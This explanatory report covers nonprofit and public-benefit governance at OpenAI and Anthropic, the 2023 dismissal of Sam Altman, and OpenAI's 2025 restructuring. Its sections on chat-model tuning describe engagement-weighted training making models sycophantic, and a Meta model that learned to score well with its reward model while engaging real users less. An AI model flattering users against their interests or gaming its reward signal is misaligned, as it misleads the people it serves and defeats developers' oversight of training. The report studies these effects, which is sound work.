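# Nonprofit control, profit incentives and model behaviour at AI developers

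## Company forms, revenue and how a model is tuned

Several leading AI developers have unusual owners or charters. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation still controls the business that sells ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the power to elect a majority of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Both companies also raise money from investors who expect a return. Competitors such as Meta are for-profit companies with no such arrangement.

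Company law partly determines whether a foundation or a trust can restrain an AI developer's pursuit of profit. Any effect of that pursuit on what a chatbot tells people depends partly on how the developer trains it.

### Who controls a company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, stockholders, but not customers or the public, elect a board of directors, which runs the company or hires the people who do. Stockholders can also remove directors and sue them. In the statement introducing its trust, Anthropic noted that only stockholders have these rights and that directors are often paid in stock.

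Delaware judges describe the directors' duty as maximising the company's long-term value for its stockholders. Other people's interests count only as a means to that end, so a board may hold back a dangerous product if it judges that doing so will eventually benefit stockholders. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a note from Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's board in the case, reports a ruling that directors need not consider their company's effects on the rest of the economy, even where their stockholders have money invested there.

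Courts seldom enforce any of this strictly, because they defer to directors' business judgment. According to the law review article *A Strong First Step* (2025), directors who flouted the profit rule would probably face no serious consequences, yet corporations often behave as if a court could enforce it. If that is right, ordinary companies pursue profit more because of culture, board elections and pay than because of judges.

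A nonprofit has no stockholders. It may earn money and own a business, but it may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. Its directors owe their duty to its mission and often choose their own successors, and the outsider with the power to enforce that duty is usually the state's attorney general. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the company restructured only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and that it made several changes as a result. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 law paper, objects that at OpenAI and Anthropic investors provide the money while self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up. Its authors' summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) points to two "fiascos", at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's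 in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, the year its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two cases are few to generalise from, though by the authors' count no other firm has ever fully insulated such people from its investors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs. Investors can take profits out of a PBC as they can from any company, and Professor Dammann says in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* that it is essentially "still a for-profit corporation". A PBC differs from other for-profit companies in its directors' duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit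 named in its charter.

Directors are under very little legal compulsion to strike this balance. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries themselves. Anthropic's charter names the long-term benefit of humanity, but being a beneficiary gives no one the right to sue. Few investors in a large private company can meet the 2% threshold. Taylor valued the Foundation's stake, about a quarter of OpenAI, at some $130 billion in October 2025, which would make 2% of the company worth roughly $10 billion. A stock market listing would allow far more investors to sue, but no one else.

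If a suit gets this far, the legal standard is lenient towards directors. A director's decision satisfies the law if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest they balance, so a board that sided with its stockholders nearly every time could probably defend its decisions if it kept good minutes. Every two years the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted the benefit, using measures that its board chooses. It does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

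Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, but no court there ruled directly on their directors' duties until July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. According to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched the market properly. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that PBC directors have no duty to focus on price alone, and it dismissed the case under the generous standard just described.

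Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton concluded, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), that directors of public benefit corporations "can and must" balance financial interests with the company's mission. The ruling confirms that they can, but whether they must remains untested, since the plaintiffs complained only about money and nobody argued that the board had neglected students. The same standard would protect directors whether they put the mission above the price or the price above the mission. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, welcome the "significant protection and flexibility" that boards enjoy. They advise boards for a living (Simmerman helped to design Anthropic's trust), and that flexibility should worry anyone hoping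 to hold a board to its mission.

The PBC form still has some use. *A Strong First Step* suggests that if the profit rule works through culture, replacing it with a different message might change what companies do. A PBC's directors also cannot claim that the law obliged them to take the most profitable course. But Anthropic judged the form insufficient because it lets directors weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. Both OpenAI and Anthropic addressed this with a controlling share class, which carries the right to choose directors separately from economic ownership. The balancing duty does not give anyone this power over the board.

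### How a chat model is tuned

A chat model starts out as a network that predicts text. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The raters may be people or, more cheaply, another AI model, which brings its own biases. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In the usual version, if the chosen answer scores *r₁* and the other scores *r₂*, training increases 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which represents the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

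The next step is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score is the reward signal, and companies often combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among others. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Before release, staff test the model and try it out, and then the company runs an A/B test, which gives two versions to random groups of users and compares what they do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that in production the process repeats, with fresh comparisons and revised reward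 models.

A business target can enter at nearly every step of tuning, perhaps least visibly in the instructions to raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of raising engagement. Training cannot optimize engagement directly, because no formula relates the wording of a reply to whether the user returns the next day. So the team asked raters which of two replies was more engaging and trained the main reward model on their choices. It also used production data to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used those predictions to help select training examples.

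Commercial incentives can also affect a model's behaviour through the weights on its reward signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction as a signal from real users of the Meta AI assistant, partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts among their first-day ratings was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers then trained three versions of one model, identical except that predicted Love reactions had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 beside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and 28% at the highest. The tone became more "positive and bubbly", and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on the signal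 could also teach a model to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!". Since only the weight differed between versions, there is little doubt that it caused these changes. However, the helpfulness score came from annotators' preferences, so its fall is at best indirect evidence that the model became less truthful.

Even if no commercial signal influenced training, a company selects for use when it tests two candidate models and releases the one that people use more. Nie and colleagues ran week-long A/B tests on each new version, and seven of the eight that they released after launch raised engagement. They also used engagement to choose between two reinforcement learning methods. A company can also optimise for engagement while the chatbot is answering. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment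 in which a reward model trained on user behaviour filtered out low-scoring replies before the user saw them. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

Training does not give a company precise control over commercial results. The twelfth version of Meta's model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high figure, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. The model had learned to produce responses that scored well with the reward model but engaged real users less. The team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

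### Engagement, retention and truth

Engagement means how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. Nie and colleagues split it into breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days (or other intervals) in the test period on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among those who used the product at all. A change can raise one and lower the other. Retention is the share of users who come back, or keep paying, after a given time. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14.

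Truthfulness means saying what the evidence supports, including when the user would prefer to hear something else. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests. Warmth alone is not sycophancy, nor is agreeing with a user who is right.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has slept four hours a night all month, feels fine, and thinks she must be one of those people who need little sleep. The chatbot could truthfully reply that such people exist but are rare, that tired people judge their own alertness badly, and that she could find out by spending a week's holiday without an alarm and noting when she wakes. That would give her a reason to come back. The false reply that four hours is enough for any adult would leave nothing to talk about, so engagement and truth don't conflict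 here. They would conflict if she would close the app on hearing the true answer but happily spend an hour planning her extra time if the chatbot told her she was one of those rare people.

Whether flattery is profitable also depends on how long the company tracks its users. A month later, a user may be exhausted and done with the chatbot. The flattery would then have lost the company a customer, though the company would have counted it as a success in a seven-day test. The source of revenue matters too, since an extra message is worth more to a company that sells advertising than to one that charges a flat subscription. So does the product. Nie and colleagues say that users expect an assistant to be knowledgeable and truthful, while social chat aims at engaging, human-like conversation. They ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on their models, but the main measures of response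 style they list cover such things as length, emoji, positive sentiment, preachiness and wrongful refusals. None of these would detect a character that agrees with a mistaken user.

### From ownership to behaviour

The claim that profit makes chatbots flatter people assumes that ownership shapes the business target, that the target shapes a product decision, and that the decision shapes the model's behaviour. Each of these steps needs separate evidence.

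| Link | What would support it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A decision that came out differently because of who appoints the directors, with minutes, testimony or a regulator's conditions to prove it | A charter or mission statement |
| Business target | Internal goals, investor documents or bonus plans that name a figure for users, time or revenue | Revenue totals from which outsiders guess at motives |
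| Product decision | A record that staff chose a reward signal, a feature or a release because of the target | A feature that happens to suit the target |
| Model behaviour | A controlled comparison of models with and without the change, using a measure of truthfulness or sycophancy | Anecdotes, or a test of engagement alone |

A company's legal form may not affect how its model behaves. A company controlled by a nonprofit may set the same growth target as one controlled by ordinary investors, and staff at either may ignore the target. A model may also flatter people when there is no commercial target, because the raters, like most people, preferred answers that agreed with them.

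The link between training and behaviour is the easiest to test, because a developer can train two versions of a model that differ in one respect. Researchers can't isolate the effect of ownership this way, because there are only a handful of leading developers, and they differ in their staff, customers and models as well as in their charters. A finding that one company's chatbot flatters less than another's is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of who appoints the directors. Better evidence would come from particular decisions, especially those where the directors and investors disagreed and there is a record of whose view prevailed.

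## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023. Microsoft, the company's biggest backer, had no vote on the decision and was not warned of it. By late the following Tuesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The board's power to dismiss him came from a structure that OpenAI devised in 2019 to take investors' money without having to put their returns first.

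### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders wanted in 2015 to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to a later TechCrunch article. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports court testimony by Ilya Sutskever, a founder and later chief scientist, that OpenAI's victory over an elite human player in a 2017 video game competition persuaded the founders that they needed a far bigger computer. They began to discuss for-profit structures that could offer a financial return. Elon Musk, another founder, did not object in principle but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. The founders could not agree on terms, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

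In March 2019 the nonprofit created OpenAI LP, a partnership under its control. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Donors to a charity earn no return, but the partnership could sell stakes to investors. OpenAI was also competing with Google and Amazon for the same specialists, and the partnership could give employees something like a start-up's shares. OpenAI called the partnership a capped-profit company because each stake had a maximum payout, and anything the stake earned beyond that went to the nonprofit.

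OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing. If it earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get $500 million.

Below the cap, every extra dollar the stake earns goes to the investor, as it would with ordinary shares. An investor whose $10 million has so far earned $50 million has the same reason as any other shareholder to want higher prices or an earlier launch. The cap changes what investors want only when they give real weight to returns above it. Suppose they can choose between a plan that is sure to return 5 times their money and a gamble with a one-in-a-hundred chance of returning 1,000 times their money and otherwise nothing.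 Without a cap, the gamble returns 10 times their money on average, so they should prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, it only returns their money on average, so they should take the sure plan.

A cap this high could discourage investors from wild bets on an enormous payoff, but it did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure. TechCrunch noted the complaint that the profits were limited "in name only" and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have worked as well. OpenAI argued in its defence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that outperforms humans, would create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe to investors and staff. If that happened, nearly all of the money would go to the nonprofit. The cap is best understood as a plan for sharing out that fortune, and it would have had almost no effect on a company that was merely very successful.

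OpenAI relied on other terms to put the mission first. Every investor and employee signed papers that placed OpenAI's Charter ahead of their returns, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. The campaign Not For Private Gain quotes a later operating agreement that gives the company's duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". heise online's *Investments are donations* describes a warning on OpenAI's website that investors could lose all their money and should consider their investment a donation. Putting the mission first was a stronger commitment than that of a public benefit corporation, whose directors need only balance mission and profit.

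These terms would have made it hard for an investor to complain that OpenAI had earned too little, but they did not stop OpenAI from earning as much as it could. When Microsoft invested later in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, Greg Brockman, another founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything. OpenAI's managers and board could decide how sparingly to use that option.

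### How the caps changed

The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor and expected the multiples to fall. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial investment. This is probably a mistake, since OpenAI told Fortune in 2019 that Microsoft was not in the first round. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", apparently for new investors. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

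Evidence from the 2026 trial fits both claims. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. A footnote added a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. GeekWire calls the $92 billion a projection, but it was probably Microsoft's cap, because the footnote closely matches the reported rise in the caps.

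At 20% a year, four increases would roughly double Microsoft's $92 billion cap to about $190 billion, and after fifteen Microsoft could have received more than 100 times its investment. Musk argued in court that the 2023 deal had removed the caps. They formally remained until the 2025 restructuring, but his argument had some merit, because a cap that rises 20% a year restrains only an investment that grows faster than that.

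High caps mattered even less to late investors. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, agreed in 2025 to invest $30 billion at a high valuation, and 100 times that sum would be $3 trillion. Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Can Not Have Money Both Ways* (2025), an opinion column, argues that early investors therefore had more to gain than SoftBank from lifting the cap.

### The board's reasons

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. These three needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever, who had a stake in OpenAI, joined them. They dismissed Altman by a vote of 4–0 and also removed Brockman as chairman.

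The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said this had hindered its ability to do its job, but gave no example of him concealing anything. In the same statement, OpenAI (2023) described the board as the governing body for all of its activities.

Witnesses gave far more detail at the trial, where Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He had spent a year gathering evidence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and had long discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirms that he sent the memo to the independent directors, not the whole board.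 *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley had believed that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors as long as its leaders kept the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice's coverage of her deposition (2026). By late 2023 the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them.

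Most of these people had fallen out with Altman, and they were testifying in a lawsuit that Musk, a business rival, had brought against him. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. The jurors did not have to decide whom to believe because they found that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). But the former directors' accounts agree with one another and with the 2023 statement. Murati, who signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, also testified that she was concerned that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

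After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary published by OpenAI, they attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This evidence doesn't support the story that directors stopped a dangerous product and investors overruled them.

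Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI, and Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The directors may well have worried about long-term safety, but their immediate complaint was that they could not oversee a chief executive whose word they doubted. Any role profit played came mainly after the vote.

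### The return

Altman negotiated with the board over the weekend without success. On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and some of its customers were approaching competitors.

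Many of the employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, or possibly more, from employees and other holders at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Split evenly among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although holdings were surely uneven. Thrive had not yet paid. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) described the sale as "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that he could be persuaded to return. The board reinstated him late on Tuesday, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track.

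Employees may have had reasons other than money for signing. According to a press report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Others may have liked Altman or resented the board's silence, and some probably signed because nearly everyone else had. The letter's 747 signatures don't show how many employees would have stayed if there had been no share sale.

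Sutskever's vote to bring Altman back is also poor evidence of whether he was protecting his money or his work. He testified that he changed sides because "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", as quoted by CTech. Saving the company protected both his stake, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and, as he saw it, years of work.

### Money, staff and a badly prepared board

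One explanation of the reversal is that investors and staff held the real power, whatever authority the legal documents gave the board. Microsoft had no board seat, but it could offer every employee a job, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so people who moved there could presumably have continued much of the same work. Investors and staff also had influence over the new board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to two possible directors because they had ties to competitors, and he suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, the staff's letter proposed Bret Taylor as a director. He became the board's chair.

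But investors could not reverse the decision by themselves. They spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and the directors appointed someone else. Some venture capitalists explored legal action, but they would have had to contest documents in which OpenAI's investors accepted that the mission came first. On Monday the board was still willing to risk staff resignations, and it gave way only after almost all employees had threatened to leave.

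The other explanation is that the directors had a defensible case and handled it badly. WilmerHale found that they acted within their broad discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry, notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that they did not expect to destabilise the company, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board that commissioned the review had an interest in this verdict, since it was keeping Altman on, and it released only a summary. But Nadella also testified that he never got "a specific answer" about the reason for the dismissal, and he called the attempt "amateur city" (Financial Times, *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was "amateur city"*). The directors had 52 pages of allegations but gave their staff roughly one sentence of explanation. On Friday they made Murati, who shared some of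 their doubts, interim chief executive, and by Monday she had signed the letter against them.

Better preparation might have kept Murati, and perhaps a few hundred others, on the board's side. It might not have been enough to keep Sutskever. He had written the memo, so a fuller explanation could not have told him anything new, and he still gave way once most of the staff seemed about to leave. But they might not have been about to leave if they had read his memo.

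The two explanations are compatible. The board's poor preparation probably explains why almost everyone signed, and Microsoft's offer explains why the directors could not wait for the staff to calm down. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with few employees, and the research would have continued at Microsoft, which answered to its shareholders. Even a director who cared only about the mission therefore had reason to give in. The directors might have avoided this by winning over Microsoft and the senior staff beforehand, but a board that needs its largest investor's consent to dismiss a chief executive is much less independent than OpenAI's formally was.

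The nonprofit's legal control still had some effect. Four directors removed the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without consulting its main investor, which a board elected by investors would have been very unlikely to do. Investors continued to treat the nonprofit's control as a real obstacle after the dismissal. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* quotes a lawyer's opinion that removing that control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors, and reports that OpenAI would have to repay its latest investors if it did not change its structure within two years.

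None of this is direct evidence of how OpenAI's models behave. No witness connected Altman's dismissal or return with a change in training, and a chatbot could have flattered its users just as much under either chief executive. The closest testimony concerns the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner said she learned about from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She said this did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed. A director who first hears of a product this way cannot ask before its launch what it was trained to do.

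## OpenAI under its foundation since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2024, less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors' condition was that their investment would become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit company within two years.

Such a condition puts pressure on directors even if no investor ever invokes it. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, so it could have repaid $6.6 billion only by raising more money, and new investors would probably have objected to the old structure too. In 2023 investors could only press the board to take Altman back, but a year later they had a contract that set a deadline for changing the structure.

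### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business". The nonprofit would have hired its own staff, pursued charitable work in health care, education and science, and owned shares in the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that it would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder. Press reports put the planned stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

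Investors wanted a new structure, but the plan needed the support of the nonprofit's directors, whose duty was to its mission. The directors may have thought that a rich charity could do more good than one controlling a company that struggled to raise money. But they were offering to give up the control that had allowed their predecessors to dismiss Altman, and outsiders had to stop them.

Those outsiders were Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the intended conversion. Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. The Delaware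 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, which is consistent with Taylor's acknowledgement that the talks led to several changes.

In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) responded to a petition against the restructuring. It said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments would fail under a fair account of the facts. OpenAI did not concede that the law had required it to change course.

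The reversal is good evidence that OpenAI's legal form can change a major decision. Officials could intervene because a charity controlled the business, whereas the founders of an ordinary start-up could have made a similar change without asking an attorney general. But the restraint came from charity law and the officials who enforce it rather than from the nonprofit's board, which had been ready to give up control.

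### Shares, directors and the Foundation's incentives

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general obtained about twenty commitments in return for not objecting. The business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, lost its right to profits above the caps, and received 26% of the equity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) gives Microsoft's stake as 27%, which leaves about 47% for employees and other investors.

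Before this exchange, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity and would have gained much only if profits exceeded the caps. It now gains about 26 cents from every dollar added to the value of OpenAI's shares. This is better for a nonprofit that wants money to spend soon, but it also gives it the same interest as any other shareholder in selling more subscriptions next year.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps. Nor has it fully disclosed the terms of the Foundation's warrant, which entitles the Foundation to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake, worth $130 billion, implies a company worth $500 billion, so the target is roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that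 the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution would serve the public better, which could bias its decisions about releasing models. The directors can't keep the gain themselves, so their conflict is milder than an investor's, but they could easily come to see a delay as a loss of money for medical research.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, called Class N. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) provides that, while the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell the company or material assets, or, with some exceptions, to issue other shares with voting rights in director elections. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up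 the Class N shares.

Other shareholders have some power over the board too. A two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need almost 67% from their 74%, or about nine in ten of their shares. They could not reach that without Microsoft, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Removal will become easier if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake. If it fell to 20%, five in six of the other shares would be enough.

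The more serious weakness is that the two boards consist largely of the same people. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also served on OpenAI Group's board. The agreement required a second Foundation-only director within a year. Directors who serve on both boards would be voting on themselves and their colleagues if they considered replacing OpenAI Group's board. In response, the attorneys general required annual training on the duties that directors owe to each board. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

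Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire these directors is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission if most of them are loyal mainly to the company. That power would still protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The Class N shares are therefore a strong defence against investors who want to take over the board, but a much weaker one against a board that already agrees with those investors.

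### The committee that can stop a release

On safety and security matters, the settlement imposes a stricter duty than the usual law of public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission on these matters, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

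The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which must approve OpenAI Group's actions in this area. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This matters because the company writes those thresholds and could otherwise avoid a confrontation by raising them. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The first chair under the new structure was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

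Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives the information the company regularly gives its directors and anything else it gives them about safety. As far as her testimony shows, Toner, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, had no such protection. But Kolter's right as chair is mostly to know what the board knows. If managers do not tell the board about a product, they may not tell him either.

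Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and outside experts. It also notes that some of the committee's powers depend on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum quotes only part of that document, so the public doesn't know exactly which decisions need the committee's approval.

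The attorneys general can also monitor the company themselves. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a material reduction in its rights, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of the company every quarter. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of other public benefit corporations. Neither OpenAI nor California can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

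### Tone, growth targets and other decisions

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" beyond including everything the committee does. The phrase fairly clearly covers a model that could help someone make a weapon or break into a bank, but it is much less clear that it covers one that compliments people too much.

| Decision | What OpenAI Group's directors must weigh | What the Foundation can do |
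|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses a serious safety or security risk | The mission alone | Demand changes or halt the release, through its committee |
| Selling the company or changing its stated mission | The mission, investors' returns and the interests of people affected | Refuse its approval, with notice to the attorneys general before it consents |
| Giving ChatGPT a warmer tone | The same balance, if the decision reaches the board | Replace directors |
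| Setting targets for users, time spent or revenue | The same balance | Replace directors |
| Prices, advertising and lobbying | The same balance | Replace directors |

Suppose a product team releases a version of ChatGPT with a warmer tone, having found that it keeps 2% more subscribers but is slightly more likely to accept a user's mistakes. This would not breach the safety clause, which applies to directors and the committee and does not cover how a product manager chooses between two versions. If the question reached the board, the directors could count the extra subscriptions in favour of the change. The Foundation's remaining option would be to replace the directors, which would be far out of proportion to a change of tone.

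The answer might be different if the warm version encouraged some users to stop taking medicine they needed. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and OpenAI promised in the same agreement to keep reducing risks "to teens and others". Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI's board in a September 2025 letter, quoted by MLex, that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and promised to enforce it. The committee could therefore make a good case for treating harmful flattery as a safety issue, but nothing in the agreement clearly obliges it to do so, and the damage from most flattery is far less obvious.

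Growth targets are even further from what the clause covers. They don't concern any particular model, and a board could approve a goal for weekly users without discussing how staff would reach it. The attorneys general required that only independent directors sit on the committee that deals with pay, which may matter if executives' bonuses depend on growth. But OpenAI Group's board decides who counts as independent, and Not For Private Gain says that some directors OpenAI treats as independent have relationships with the company, through other entities, that could bias them.

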